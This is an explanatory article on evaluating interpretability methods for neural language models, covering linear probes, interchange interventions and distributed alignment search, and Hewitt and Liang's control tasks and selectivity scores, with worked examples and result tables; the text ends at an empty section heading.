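# Control tasks in the causal evaluation of interpretability methods

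## Probes, interventions and why their scores are hard to compare

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Many of its methods try to locate where a network represents some property of its input, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. One way to check whether a method has found anything is to run it on a control task, an arbitrary task of the same form as the real one. If the method scores nearly as well on the control task, its success on the real one probably comes more from the method's flexibility than from the network. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 for probes, which read information out of a network. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), a benchmark of interpretability methods, applied the idea to interventions, which change a network's internal state and record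 what happens to the output.

Whether the check works equally well for both depends on how probes and interventions operate, and on what a score means for each.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each one a vector, a list of numbers. The model's layers then revise these vectors in sequence. Here, an activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, has 28 layers, so a sentence of twenty tokens produces 560 activations, each containing 3,072 numbers.

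In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, a layer adds to the vector it receives and does not overwrite it. If h(ℓ) stands for the activation after layer ℓ, then, leaving aside some rescaling steps,

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other token positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position on its own. Each layer only adds to the activation, so the activation at any depth equals the initial vector plus everything the layers have contributed so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, shows this by unrolling the formula. The running sum is called the residual stream, a way of describing transformers that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

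Arora and colleagues point out that information from the input can affect the output only if it is present in the residual stream of at least one token at every layer. If a model chooses between "is" and "are" by whether the subject is singular or plural, some activation at each layer must contain that information, though it need not be in any single entry of the vector. A common working hypothesis is that networks represent many properties as directions. Under this hypothesis, each such property has a feature direction, a fixed vector a whose dot product with the activation (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results) measures how strongly the property is present. Barez and colleagues list known exceptions, but all the methods compared here rely on some version of the hypothesis.

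### What a probe's accuracy measures

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from an activation. To build one for grammatical number, a researcher runs the network on a few hundred sentences, saves the activation at a chosen layer and token, labels each activation as singular or plural, and fits the classifier to the labeled activations. A linear probe for two classes computes a·x + c, where x is the activation, a is a vector of learned weights and c is a learned constant. The sign of the result gives the predicted class, for example positive for plural and negative for singular. Probing does not change the network.

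Accuracy on fresh sentences then measures how well a linear rule can recover the property from those activations, not whether the layers above use it. Those layers may depend on the direction a or on another direction that also carries the number, or they may not use the number at this position. Information is called decodable if a probe can recover it and used if it affects the output, so information can be decodable without being used.

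In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) study in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. They chose eight simple tasks, including capitalizing a word, repeating it, counting its letters, doubling a number and naming the sentiment of a word. Each prompt contained five worked examples of one task followed by a new input, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored at least 96% on every task. To identify the task from the model's activations, they used a simple probe that averaged the activations for each task and assigned a new activation to the task with the nearest average. The probe's accuracy was 100% from layer 4 upwards at the last token of the worked examples, and peaked at 83% in layer 12 at the first token of the new input. Guessing would give 12.5%.

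Cheng and Zhang then intervened at the same places. They averaged the activation over ten prompts for one task, wrote that average into a prompt for a different task at the same layer and position, and checked whether the model switched to the first task. It never did, at either position, in any of the 28 layers. When they set the activation at the last example token in layer 14 to zero, the model's accuracy stayed at 100%, so the model evidently did not need that activation.

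The network did use the information in the examples, though. When Cheng and Zhang replaced the activations at all the example tokens together in layer 8, the network switched tasks in 96% of 50 trials for one pair of tasks, but the mean over all 56 ordered pairs was 16.7%, and only seven pairs reached 50%. The zeros therefore show that probe accuracy at a position is a bad guide to what that position does. Here it even ranked the positions in the wrong order. Noise at the last example token, where the probe was perfect, did not reduce the network's accuracy, while noise at the first token of the new input, where the probe did worse, reduced it by 53 to 100% in layers 0 to 14.

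There are also ordinary reasons to discount the probe's 100% accuracy. The last example token belongs to an answer, and a word in capitals or the word "positive" reveals a good deal about the task by itself; the probe already scored 75% at layer 0. The test set also looks small, since every accuracy in the layer-by-layer results is a multiple of 1/24. Neither point justifies inferring that the model uses the information a probe can decode, and the first, if anything, explains how that inference goes wrong.

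Some of what a single probe relies on may drive the model's answer, while a good part of it has much less effect. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and split the activations into thousands of learned components. They ranked the components once by alignment with the probe's weights and once by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to them. The top 100 components in each ranking had twelve in common. Removing 16 components that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer for 13% of statements, compared with 6% for 16 that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random ones.

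### Swapping one direction

An interchange intervention tests use directly. It needs two inputs, which Arora and colleagues take from templates such as this one for agreement between subject and verb:

- The author near the senators → is
- The authors near the senators → are

The first sentence is the base, the input the network runs on. The second is the source, which provides the replacement value. The sentences differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. The noun nearest the verb, "senators", is plural in both, so it doesn't help determine the verb's form.

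The researcher runs the network on the source sentence and saves the activation at "authors" in some layer. The researcher then runs the network on the base sentence, replacing all or part of the activation at "author" in the same layer with the saved values. The later layers compute as usual. If "are" is now the more likely verb, the transplanted part carried information that the verb depends on. *CausalGym* measures the size of the shift with the log odds-ratio.

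Replacing the whole activation is a blunt test, because it copies everything that distinguishes the two sentences at that point and leaves open how the network represents number. The narrower version swaps only the component along one feature direction. Write f(b) for the base activation, f(s) for the source activation and a for the direction. The new activation is

f(b) + (f(s)·a − f(b)·a) a

The bracketed term is a single number, the difference between the source and base activations along a. The formula moves the base activation by that amount in the direction a and does not change anything perpendicular to a.

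A two-dimensional example shows how the intervention works. Let f(b) = (1, 2), f(s) = (8, 3) and a = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Then f(b)·a = 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2 and f(s)·a = 4.8 + 2.4 = 7.2. The difference is 5, and 5a = (3, 4), so the new activation is (1, 2) + (3, 4) = (4, 6), which differs from both original activations. Its component along a is 2.4 + 4.8 = 7.2, the same as the source's, and its component along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) is 0.4, the same as the base's.

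The formula assumes that a has length one. Doubling the vector to (1.2, 1.6) makes the difference 10 and the step 10 × (1.2, 1.6) = (12, 16). The activation then lands at (13, 18), four times as far from the base as it should. In general, the step grows with the square of the vector's length. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) write the same formula with an explicit unit vector in *Pretty Linear Liars*, and scale a probe's weights to length one before using them as a direction.

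A probe can supply a because it also depends on the activation only through one dot product. After a swap along the probe's weight vector, the edited activation has the source's value of a·x, so by construction the probe gives the same output on it as on the source. The test measures whether the swap also succeeds for the rest of the network. Other methods can supply a too. For example, one can subtract the average activation of the singular sentences from that of the plural ones and use the difference. Arora and colleagues compare seven methods this way, each of which only supplies a direction.

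### Training the direction on the outcome

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, chooses the direction by what the swap does to the output. Training starts from a random a and keeps the network's weights frozen. For each pair of sentences the procedure carries out the swap, lets the network finish its computation, and looks up the probability it gives to the source's answer ("are", in the example). Gradient descent then adjusts a to raise that probability. With y_s for the source's answer and p_a for the network under a swap along a, the one-dimensional version in *CausalGym* minimises

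−Σ log p_a(y_s | b, s)

where the sum runs over the training pairs. Arora and colleagues use 400 pairs and 100 update steps per direction, so the search is cheap.

The original method is more general. It learns a rotation of the whole activation space, swaps a chosen number of the rotated coordinates and rotates back. Swapping one coordinate gives the formula above. Geiger and colleagues explain why the rotation is needed with a tiny network that computes "p and q" from two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its hidden layer rotates the input pair by 20 degrees to produce two values, h₁ and h₂, and the network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. It is right on all four inputs. To test whether h₁ stores p, we can replace its value for the base input (0, 1) with its value for the source input (1, 1). If h₁ stored p, the output would change to "true", because p and q would both be 1. But the source's h₁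 is 0.60 and the base's h₂ is 0.94, and their sum of 1.54 is below 1.8, so the network outputs "false". The network does represent p, but along a direction that isn't aligned with either neuron. Undoing the 20-degree rotation before the swap makes the first coordinate equal to p, and the swap then works every time.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) turns such checks into a score. It requires a hypothesised algorithm, here "store p, store q, output their conjunction", that predicts the output after every swap:

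IIA = (swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction) / (all swaps)

The tiny network has four possible bases and four possible sources, which gives 16 swaps. Swapping h₁ matches the prediction in 15 of them, all but the pair above, and swapping the rotated coordinate matches in all 16. A direction that is 20 degrees off can therefore have an IIA of 94%. For the sentences about authors, the algorithm would store the subject's number and choose the verb from it, so a swap counts as a success if the network gives the source's verb. IIA measures only whether the output matches, so a swap that raises "are" from 1% to 40% but leaves "is" more likely still counts as a failure, although the log odds-ratio would reflect the change.

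DAS can find structure that a search through groups of neurons misses. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation (both equal or both unequal). For the algorithm that computes the two equalities separately, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer, while an exhaustive search over neuron groups reached at most 0.60. The gap is large, even though these figures come from the training data, which favours the method with more adjustable parameters.

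The score is based on the theory of causal abstraction, which specifies when a simple algorithm counts as a faithful summary of a more complicated system. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses IIA as the graded version of that relation, for the usual case of an imperfect match. The measure is still used in the same form. For example, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) applies DAS and IIA to how language models track pronouns.

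### One method trains on the test

Probes and DAS can be compared by running the same swap with each method's direction and measuring which moves the output more, but the comparison is not straightforward because the two methods are trained differently. A probe is trained on activations and labels, without using the network's output. DAS minimises a loss computed from the network's output after the swap, and the gradient reaches its direction *a* through every layer above it. Among the seven methods in *CausalGym*, only DAS has a causal training objective.

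An experiment by Emneby and colleagues shows the asymmetry. They gave Llama-2-7B a person's name followed by "was born in 19" and used its next-digit probabilities to calculate an expected decade between 0 and 9. Then they swapped the activation along one direction between two people, at the last token of the name in layer 8, and measured how far the expected decade remained from the source person's true decade. They found the direction using three methods: an ordinary least-squares probe for birth year, a ridge probe (the same regression with a penalty on large weights) and DAS. Lower is better in both loss columns.

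| Direction | Error in decoding birth year | Error after the swap | Angle to the DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

The least-squares probe decodes best, but intervening with it leaves the error at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. DAS decodes worst but steers best, with an error of 6.4. Each method does best on the quantity it was trained to minimise, and Emneby and colleagues say the success of DAS on the intervention test is unsurprising. That success is also modest, because the errors are mean squares and 6.4 still means a typical miss of about two and a half decades, compared with 3.7 with no intervention.

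The least-squares probe fails because of how regression sets its weights. In each principal direction of the activations, the weight is the covariance with the target divided by the variance of the activations. Where the activations hardly vary, a tiny accidental covariance produces a huge weight, and the probe ends up pointing in directions that the network does not use. The ridge penalty reduces this effect by enlarging the divisor. A test on unseen names would have revealed the problem here, because the least-squares probe's error rose to 0.38 on them while the ridge probe's stayed at 0.28. Testing on unseen data would not have helped in the second experiment, on a toy transformer, because the least-squares probe decoded unseen sequences about ten times better than the ridge probe, even though swaps along the least-squares probe's directions still had no effect.

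The ridge probe's direction comes from decoding alone, although Emneby and colleagues used the intervention test to choose the penalty strength from a list of candidates. It is still only 26 degrees from the DAS direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. This agreement between two quite different procedures is some evidence that, despite the suspicion against it, DAS found something real in this instance.

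A higher causal score for DAS than for a probe does not by itself show that DAS found the direction the network uses. For a swap to work, the difference f(s)·a − f(b)·a must distinguish singular from plural subjects, and a step along a must push the output towards the right verb. If the network represents number along one direction and chooses the verb from it, that direction meets both conditions. But gradient descent can also reach a low loss by combining a component that meets the first condition with one that meets the second, whether or not the network connects them. Training a probe optimises only for the first condition. DAS may therefore score higher because it found the direction the network uses and the probe missed it, or because it had a training signal that the probe lacked. Scoring on new sentences, as Arora and colleagues do, rules out memorised pairs but little else, since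 a direction that changes the verb through a route the network does not normally use will do so in new sentences too.

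## Control tasks and selectivity in probing

A milder version of the suspicion about DAS applies to probes. A flexible enough classifier with enough labeled activations might learn to do the task by itself, with the network supplying little more than a record of which words were in the sentence. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) argues that if the activations preserve the sentence without loss, a sufficiently expressive probe can learn any task on top of them. Hewitt's blog post about the paper, *Designing and Interpreting Probes* (2019), compares the network to a camera. We can train a classifier on a camera's images without concluding that the camera has learned to recognize objects.

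Hewitt and Liang ran their experiments on ELMo, a language model that Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Deep contextualized word representations*. ELMo builds a vector for each word from its characters and passes it through two layers of LSTMs, recurrent networks that process a sentence one word at a time. Each layer processes the sentence in both directions and produces 1,024 numbers per word. Adding these vectors to existing systems set new records on six language tasks in 2018. Transformers have since replaced ELMo, so Hewitt and Liang's results are now of interest mostly for what they show about probes.

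### A random label for every word

The main task was part-of-speech tagging. The probe had to use the activation at a word to pick the right tag (singular noun, past-tense verb and so on) from the 45 in the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated collection of newspaper text. The control task used the same sentences, activations and set of 45 tags, but replaced each word's correct tag with an arbitrary one.

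The replacement depends on the difference between a word type, which is the word as a vocabulary item, and a word token, which is one occurrence of it in a text. For each type v, Hewitt and Liang draw a tag C(v) at random, independently of every other type. All tokens of that type then carry that tag, whatever the sentence:

f_control(x₁, …, x_T) = (C(x₁), …, C(x_T))

They draw the tags in proportion to their frequency in the real data, so common tags stay common.

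A five-word sentence is enough to show the effect. Suppose the probe trains on "Old dogs guard the sheep" and there are four tags, each equally likely to be drawn.

| Word | Real tag in this sentence | Control tag |
|---|---|---|
| old | adjective | noun |
| dogs | noun | verb |
| guard | verb | determiner |
| the | determiner | noun |
| sheep | noun | adjective |

Suppose the test sentence is "The dogs guard the old guard". In the real task, "guard" is a verb the first time and a noun the second, while in the control task it is a determiner both times. A probe that only recognizes each word and recalls its training label gets all six control tags right, but it gets only five of the six real tags, missing the final "guard". To get that tag right, it needs information about the context.

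The example also shows why the control task is hard to learn. "Dogs" and "sheep" share a real tag, and if the network gives nouns similar activations, the probe can learn one rule for both. Their control tags are unrelated, so the probe has to learn each word's tag separately.

Hewitt and Liang require a control task to have structure and randomness. Structure means that a token's label depends only on its word type, so the probe can apply what it learns from training sentences to new ones. Randomness means that each type's label is drawn independently at random, so the network cannot have learned the labels during training. The probe therefore has to learn the labels itself, although *Probing via Prompting* (2022) later showed that its score on the control task also depends on the network's activations.

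The probe cannot learn the label of a word that does not occur in training. The best possible control score is therefore the share of test tokens whose types occurred in training, plus the remaining share multiplied by chance accuracy. If the test sentence ended in "wolves", the best possible score would be 5/6 + 1/6 × 1/4, or 87.5%.

When the training and test data share no types, the ceiling drops to chance and the control task stops measuring memorization. This happened to Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, which used Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, two small transformers. Some of their probes predicted how frequent a word or short word sequence is, and were tested only on words and sequences absent from the training data. They scored the probes by R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and negative for predictions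 worse than always guessing the average. The control R² was negative throughout training, so subtracting it gave a result above the real probe's score, and in some cases above 1. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, leaves out control tasks because none of its test words occur in the training data, so a memorized list would not help the probe.

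### Why the labels are not simply shuffled

A simpler control would give every token its own random label, regardless of type. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) did the equivalent with image classifiers in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced the labels of CIFAR10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, with random ones and trained an Inception network on them. The network fitted the training pictures perfectly but scored 9.8% on the test pictures, no better than chance.

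That experiment shows how much a network can memorize, but only on the training set. On new examples every classifier scores at chance, however flexible it is, because the labels follow no rule. If "guard" is labeled at random as a noun in one sentence and a determiner in the next, a linear probe and a large network do equally badly on the third. If each word type has a fixed label instead, the labels follow an arbitrary rule. Probes differ in how well they can learn this rule, so their scores on new sentences also differ.

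Some later work credits Hewitt and Liang but shuffles the labels instead. *ChronoLens* (2026), on language change, subtracts the accuracy of a probe trained on permuted labels. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles whole sequences of labels between inputs. On its parity task, where the baseline is 50%, average control accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%. Subtracting an accuracy this close to the baseline shows how far the real probe is above the baseline. The control would also expose a leak between training and test data, but it does not measure how much the probe could have memorized.

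### The version for dependency edges

Hewitt and Liang built a second control task for syntax. In a dependency tree, each word except the root points to a parent, the word it grammatically depends on. In "Old dogs guard the sheep", "old" points to "dogs", "the" points to "sheep", and both nouns point to "guard", the root. The probe receives the activations of the whole sentence and predicts the position of each word's parent.

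Here the set of possible answers depends on the sentence, since a five-word sentence has no position nine. So they draw a behavior for each type instead of a fixed answer, choosing with equal probability among three:

- attach to self: the answer is the word's own position;
- attach to first: the answer is position 1;
- attach to last: the answer is the final position.

If "dogs" is randomly assigned "last", its answer is 5 in the training sentence above and 6 in the test sentence. The resulting arrows don't have to form a tree, because the evaluation scores each word separately, as it does in the real task, and skips the root.

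### Selectivity on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang define the selectivity of a probe as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

with both accuracies measured on sentences outside the training set. High selectivity means that the probe does well on the real labels and would have done much worse if it had needed to memorize a label for each word.

For parts of speech, they compared a linear probe with MLP probes, small neural networks with one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units. For dependency edges, they replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one, which scores each candidate parent by multiplying the two words' activations through a learned matrix. The table gives results for ELMo's first layer, with accuracy in percent and selectivity in percentage points. The first three columns of numbers are for the default settings, which don't limit the probe.

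| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity | Selectivity with dropout | Selectivity after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 29.8 | 33.0 |
| Parts of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 16.6 |
| Parts of speech, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 15.4 |
| Dependency edges, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 | 16.7 | 7.9 |
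| Dependency edges, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 6.2 |
| Dependency edges, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 3.0 |

On part-of-speech tagging, the hidden layer raises real accuracy by 0.1 points and control accuracy by 21.6 points. A reader who saw only the 97.3% real accuracy would not know that the same probe could learn arbitrary labels for thousands of words almost as well. Hewitt and Liang infer that the MLP's small advantage may come from its greater expressivity, the range of input-output mappings it can produce, rather than from additional information in ELMo.

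The linear probe also fits many of the random labels, getting 71.2% of them right. A linear map from 1,024 numbers to 45 tags has 46,080 weights, so it can store a lot of information even though researchers often choose linear probes for their simplicity.

The dependency results are harder to interpret. The probe with one hidden layer learned the random attachments slightly better than the real syntax, so its selectivity was negative. But the MLPs also beat the bilinear probe on real accuracy by three to five points. After tuning for selectivity, the probe with two hidden layers still outperformed the bilinear probe, 92.8 to 91.0. Hewitt and Liang conclude that a bilinear function cannot extract some of ELMo's syntactic information, and that an MLP can therefore be the right choice despite its lower selectivity. The rows for the two tasks are not comparable, because one control task has 45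 possible labels per word and the other has three possible behaviors.

### Limiting the probe

Researchers already knew that probes should not be too complex, and usually tried to limit their complexity with methods that reduce overfitting. Hewitt and Liang tested five ways of limiting a probe to see which lowered accuracy on the control task without lowering it on the real task.

Shrinking the hidden layer worked best for parts of speech. Cutting it from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the one-layer MLP's accuracy from 97.3 to 97.2 on the real task and from 92.8 to 80.6 on the control task. For dependency edges, about 50 units were enough. Hidden layers with hundreds of units, which were common at the time, were evidently much larger than these tasks required.

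The number of weights in a probe is a poor guide to how much it can memorize, as a comparison of two tuned part-of-speech probes shows. According to the settings listed with the results, the linear probe reduces the activation to ten numbers and then computes the 45 tag scores from those. The one-layer MLP does almost the same, but sets any negative values among the ten to zero. With this nonlinear step, control accuracy rises from 64.0 to 80.6, and real accuracy from 97.0 to 97.2.

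Training on fewer sentences (4,000 or 400 instead of 39,832) also raised selectivity for parts of speech. This fits the idea that a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a list of exceptions. For dependency edges, it lowered accuracy on the real task too much. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, helped there, but only at strengths that would have been hard to guess in advance. Stopping training early had little effect on the part-of-speech probes but helped the dependency MLPs somewhat.

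Dropout, which randomly sets some of the probe's inputs and hidden values to zero during training, was the most popular of these methods but did not reliably help. A dropout rate of 0.4 lowered the selectivity of both part-of-speech MLPs. The bilinear probe was the main exception. Its selectivity rose from 6.6 to 16.7 with dropout, well above the 7.9 it reached with the weight decay that Hewitt and Liang picked for it. (The paper's discussion gives 16.7 as the default figure, but its results table lists it under dropout.) Hewitt and Liang chose the tuned settings by hand with selectivity in mind and report accuracy on the development set, so the last column is probably somewhat optimistic.

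Hewitt and Liang also trained ten linear probes and ten one-layer MLPs on part-of-speech tagging and compared their errors. The MLPs were better at the subtle distinction between adjectives and nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment". But they often tagged the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, when the correct tag is singular. The linear probes made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP picks up signs of plurality and signs of a proper name separately and combines them itself. If so, the probe has drawn a distinction that the network does not make. They inspected the errors manually, so this finding is little more than an illustration.

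### The untrained network

The most common check on probes before 2019 was a random-network control. The researcher trains the same probe on the same task, using the activations of a network with random weights, and compares the scores. A control task instead keeps the original network and replaces the labels.

Zhang and Bowman (2018) had made such a comparison in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, probing untrained LSTMs alongside LSTMs trained for several purposes, including translation and language modeling. A baseline that gave every word its most frequent tag, without any network, was right 89.9% of the time. The best trained network reached 97.0% and an untrained one 93.8%, so a network with random weights achieved more than half of the best network's improvement over the baseline.

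Their explanation was that a random LSTM mixes the identities of neighboring words into each activation, and a probe with plenty of data can memorize which combinations go with which tags. Two results support this. When they trained the probes on 1% of the data, the untrained network's score fell to 74.5%, below the word list's 81.8%, while the best trained network still reached 94.8%. They also trained classifiers to identify a neighboring word from an activation, and these did better on the untrained network than on any trained one. Training evidently made the activations more useful for grammar but reduced how well they recorded the surrounding words.

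### Which layer represents parts of speech better

Several studies had found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Peters and colleagues, for example, reported accuracies of 97.3% and 96.8%. Taken alone, this gap suggests that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with control tasks and added an untrained network that runs an LSTM with random weights on ELMo's trained word vectors, so only the part that brings in context is random. The control column below is derived from the other two.

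| Activations | Linear: real task | Linear: control task | Linear: selectivity | One hidden layer: real task | One hidden layer: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

With the linear probe, the second layer's accuracy on the real task is 0.6 points lower than the first layer's, but its selectivity is 5.4 points higher. Its selectivity is higher only because its probe scores 6.0 points lower on the control task.

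Hewitt and Liang explain this by word identity. A word is usually enough to predict its tag, as the 89.9% for the simple word list shows. The first layer is closer to the input, so a probe can identify the word more easily there and may use it to choose a tag when the network's grammatical information is not enough. The extra 0.6 points might then reflect better access to words rather than a better representation of grammar. The result is compatible with this explanation but does not establish it, because a probe that can identify a word does not necessarily rely on it for the real task. Hewitt likewise writes in a blog post that the finding "merely reopens the question".

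The second layer's tagging accuracy is close to the untrained network's, 0.3 points higher with the linear probe and 0.1 points lower with the MLP. But words are much harder to identify from the second layer, where accuracy on the linear control task is 10.5 points lower. For the probe to reach about the same tagging accuracy with less access to words, the activations must contain something else that is informative about parts of speech, which tagging accuracy alone would not reveal. Hewitt and Liang draw this conclusion, and it is better supported than their suggestion about the two layers because it agrees with what Zhang and Bowman found by cutting the training data.

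For dependency edges, the untrained network was already well behind on accuracy, with 79.9% using the bilinear probe against 89.7% for ELMo's first layer and 84.5% for its second, so selectivity adds less here. The paper describes the second layer as more selective than the first with every probe, but with the bilinear probe the first layer is slightly more selective (6.7 to 6.2).

Word identity is still easy to read from newer models. Wang and colleagues probed two Pythia models at 19 points during training for two syntactic properties, a word's distance from its parent and its depth in the syntax tree. Selectivity was negative at every point in both models, because the random word labels were easier to decode than the real ones. But it rose steadily during training, so a negative value did not mean that the network had learned nothing about these properties.

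### Properties that do not belong to words

A control task of this kind needs inputs that recur, so that the probe can memorize a label for each and reuse it. Words recur often, but whole sentences almost never do. In the review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) therefore judged control tasks well suited to word-level properties but found it less clear how to apply them to sentence-level ones.

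One way around this is to identify another feature the probe could exploit and assign the random labels by that feature. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this with position. Its probes separate activations that lead to a recovery from those that lead to a failure. Because success rates differ between positions, a probe could do well by decoding the position and predicting its usual success rate. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, which is Hewitt and Liang's construction with positions in place of word types. The other shuffles the real labels among the activations at each position, which preserves the position's success rate but breaks the link between individual activations and their outcomes.

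The study scores its probes by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. All 50 probes in the main analysis had positive selectivity against the shuffled control, with an average of 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B. Shuffling is the right choice here because the purpose is to rule out one particular shortcut, not to measure how much the probe can memorize.

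## What a selectivity score means in probing

Researchers usually take high selectivity as a sign that a probe's score reflects the network's activations and not the probe's own flexibility. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Only the probe can learn the control task, because the network never saw the random labels.
2. The control score therefore measures how much the probe can memorize.
3. The probe would use the same capacity on the real task, which inflates its score there.
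4. Subtracting the control score removes this inflation, and the remainder reflects the activations.

Hewitt and Liang write that control tasks "can only be learned by the probe itself". They are more careful about the later steps, where they recommend selectivity for building intuition about a probe and its activations together. They compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their materials as well as their skill.

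Other papers apply the argument more mechanically. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) trains probes on vision-language models to predict the letter of the right answer to multiple-choice questions, and attributes any above-chance score on random letters to the probe's capacity. But it draws a separate random letter for each question and scores the probes by cross-validation. If no question appears twice, this control has the same weakness as shuffled labels, and every probe should score at chance, about 25%.

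### The control score also depends on the activations

The control score depends on the network's activations as well as the probe. Researchers draw the control labels at random after the network is trained, so the network cannot have learned them, and the probe has to memorize each word's label. But the probe must also identify the word from the activations, which determine how easily it can do so.

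*Probing via Prompting* tested this on GPT-2, a small transformer, using a linear probe, an MLP probe and prompting to predict parts of speech. Prompting puts 200 trained vectors in front of the sentence and reads the tag from GPT-2's next-token prediction. The study ran all three methods on the trained network and on a copy with random weights. Accuracy is in percent, and selectivity is for the trained network.

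| Method | Trained: real task | Trained: control task | Selectivity | Random: real task | Random: control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| MLP probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

The control score depends on the network as well as the probe. It was lower on the random network by 13 points for the linear probe, 24 for the MLP and 67 for prompting, which scored barely above the 6.6% from always guessing the most common label. Selectivity and the random-network control both rank the linear probe above the MLP, but they give opposite results for prompting. Its selectivity is the lowest of the three, which suggests that it does the most learning of its own, but it learns almost nothing from the random network, which suggests that it does the least.

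The size of the drop is partly due to the setup, which randomized every part of the copy, including the word vectors, and trained each method for a single pass over the data. The MLP's 47.9% on the real task is far below the roughly 90% that a plain word list can reach, so the probe evidently had trouble identifying words. Hewitt and Liang's untrained network, which kept ELMo's trained word vectors, had a higher control score than ELMo itself. The direction of the effect therefore depends on what is randomized, but in both studies the same probe with the same kind of labels scored differently on different activations.

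The control score measures how well a given probe can learn arbitrary word labels from a given set of activations. This is enough for comparing two probes on the same activations, which was Hewitt and Liang's main use of it. Comparisons between layers or networks can be misleading, since selectivity can rise simply because words are harder to identify from one set of activations than from another.

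### Whether a probe memorizes when it does not have to

Wang and colleagues describe selectivity as discounting the part of a score that a probe "can obtain by memorizing a label" for each word. But a probe that can memorize thousands of labels may not do so when a simple rule gives the same answers, and in that case there is nothing to discount.

Hewitt and Liang's results suggest that memorization adds little to real accuracy. When they cut their MLP from 1,000 hidden units to 10, its control accuracy fell by 12 points and its real accuracy by 0.1. If memorized tags had contributed much to real accuracy, it should have fallen much further.

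*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) provides more direct evidence, using the same ELMo activations and the same two tasks. Voita and Titov trained probes with a method that removes unneeded units. Each probe started with 1,024 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On ELMo's first layer, the probe for real tags kept 664 inputs and hidden layers of 55 and 35 units, while the probe for random tags kept 824 inputs and hidden layers of 272 and 260. The real task therefore used about 40,000 weights and the control task about 307,000.

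ELMo computes its word vectors before taking any context into account, so a probe on these vectors can only map words to tags. The real task needed hidden layers of only 33 and 49 units for 93.5% accuracy, while the control task needed 214 and 137. Even when the probe relies entirely on the word, then, it seems to exploit similarities between words instead of storing a separate entry for each. However, this pruning method favors small probes, and an ordinary probe might still memorize some tags because nothing discourages it. The experiment shows that the real task does not require much memorization, but not that none takes place.

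Memorization also helps less on the real task than on the control task, because a memorized list of words and tags fails whenever a word's tag changes with context. A control score of 93% therefore cannot mean that memorization accounts for 93 points of the real score.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* avoids this mismatch by shuffling within positions, which makes the shortcut exactly as useful in the control as in the real task. The equivalent for parts of speech would be to shuffle the real tags among all occurrences of each word. If "guard" is a verb in 60% of its occurrences, it would still be tagged as a verb in 60% of them, but the context would no longer indicate which. The difference between the two scores would then show how much the probe gains from information beyond the word itself.

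### Why more information cannot be the goal

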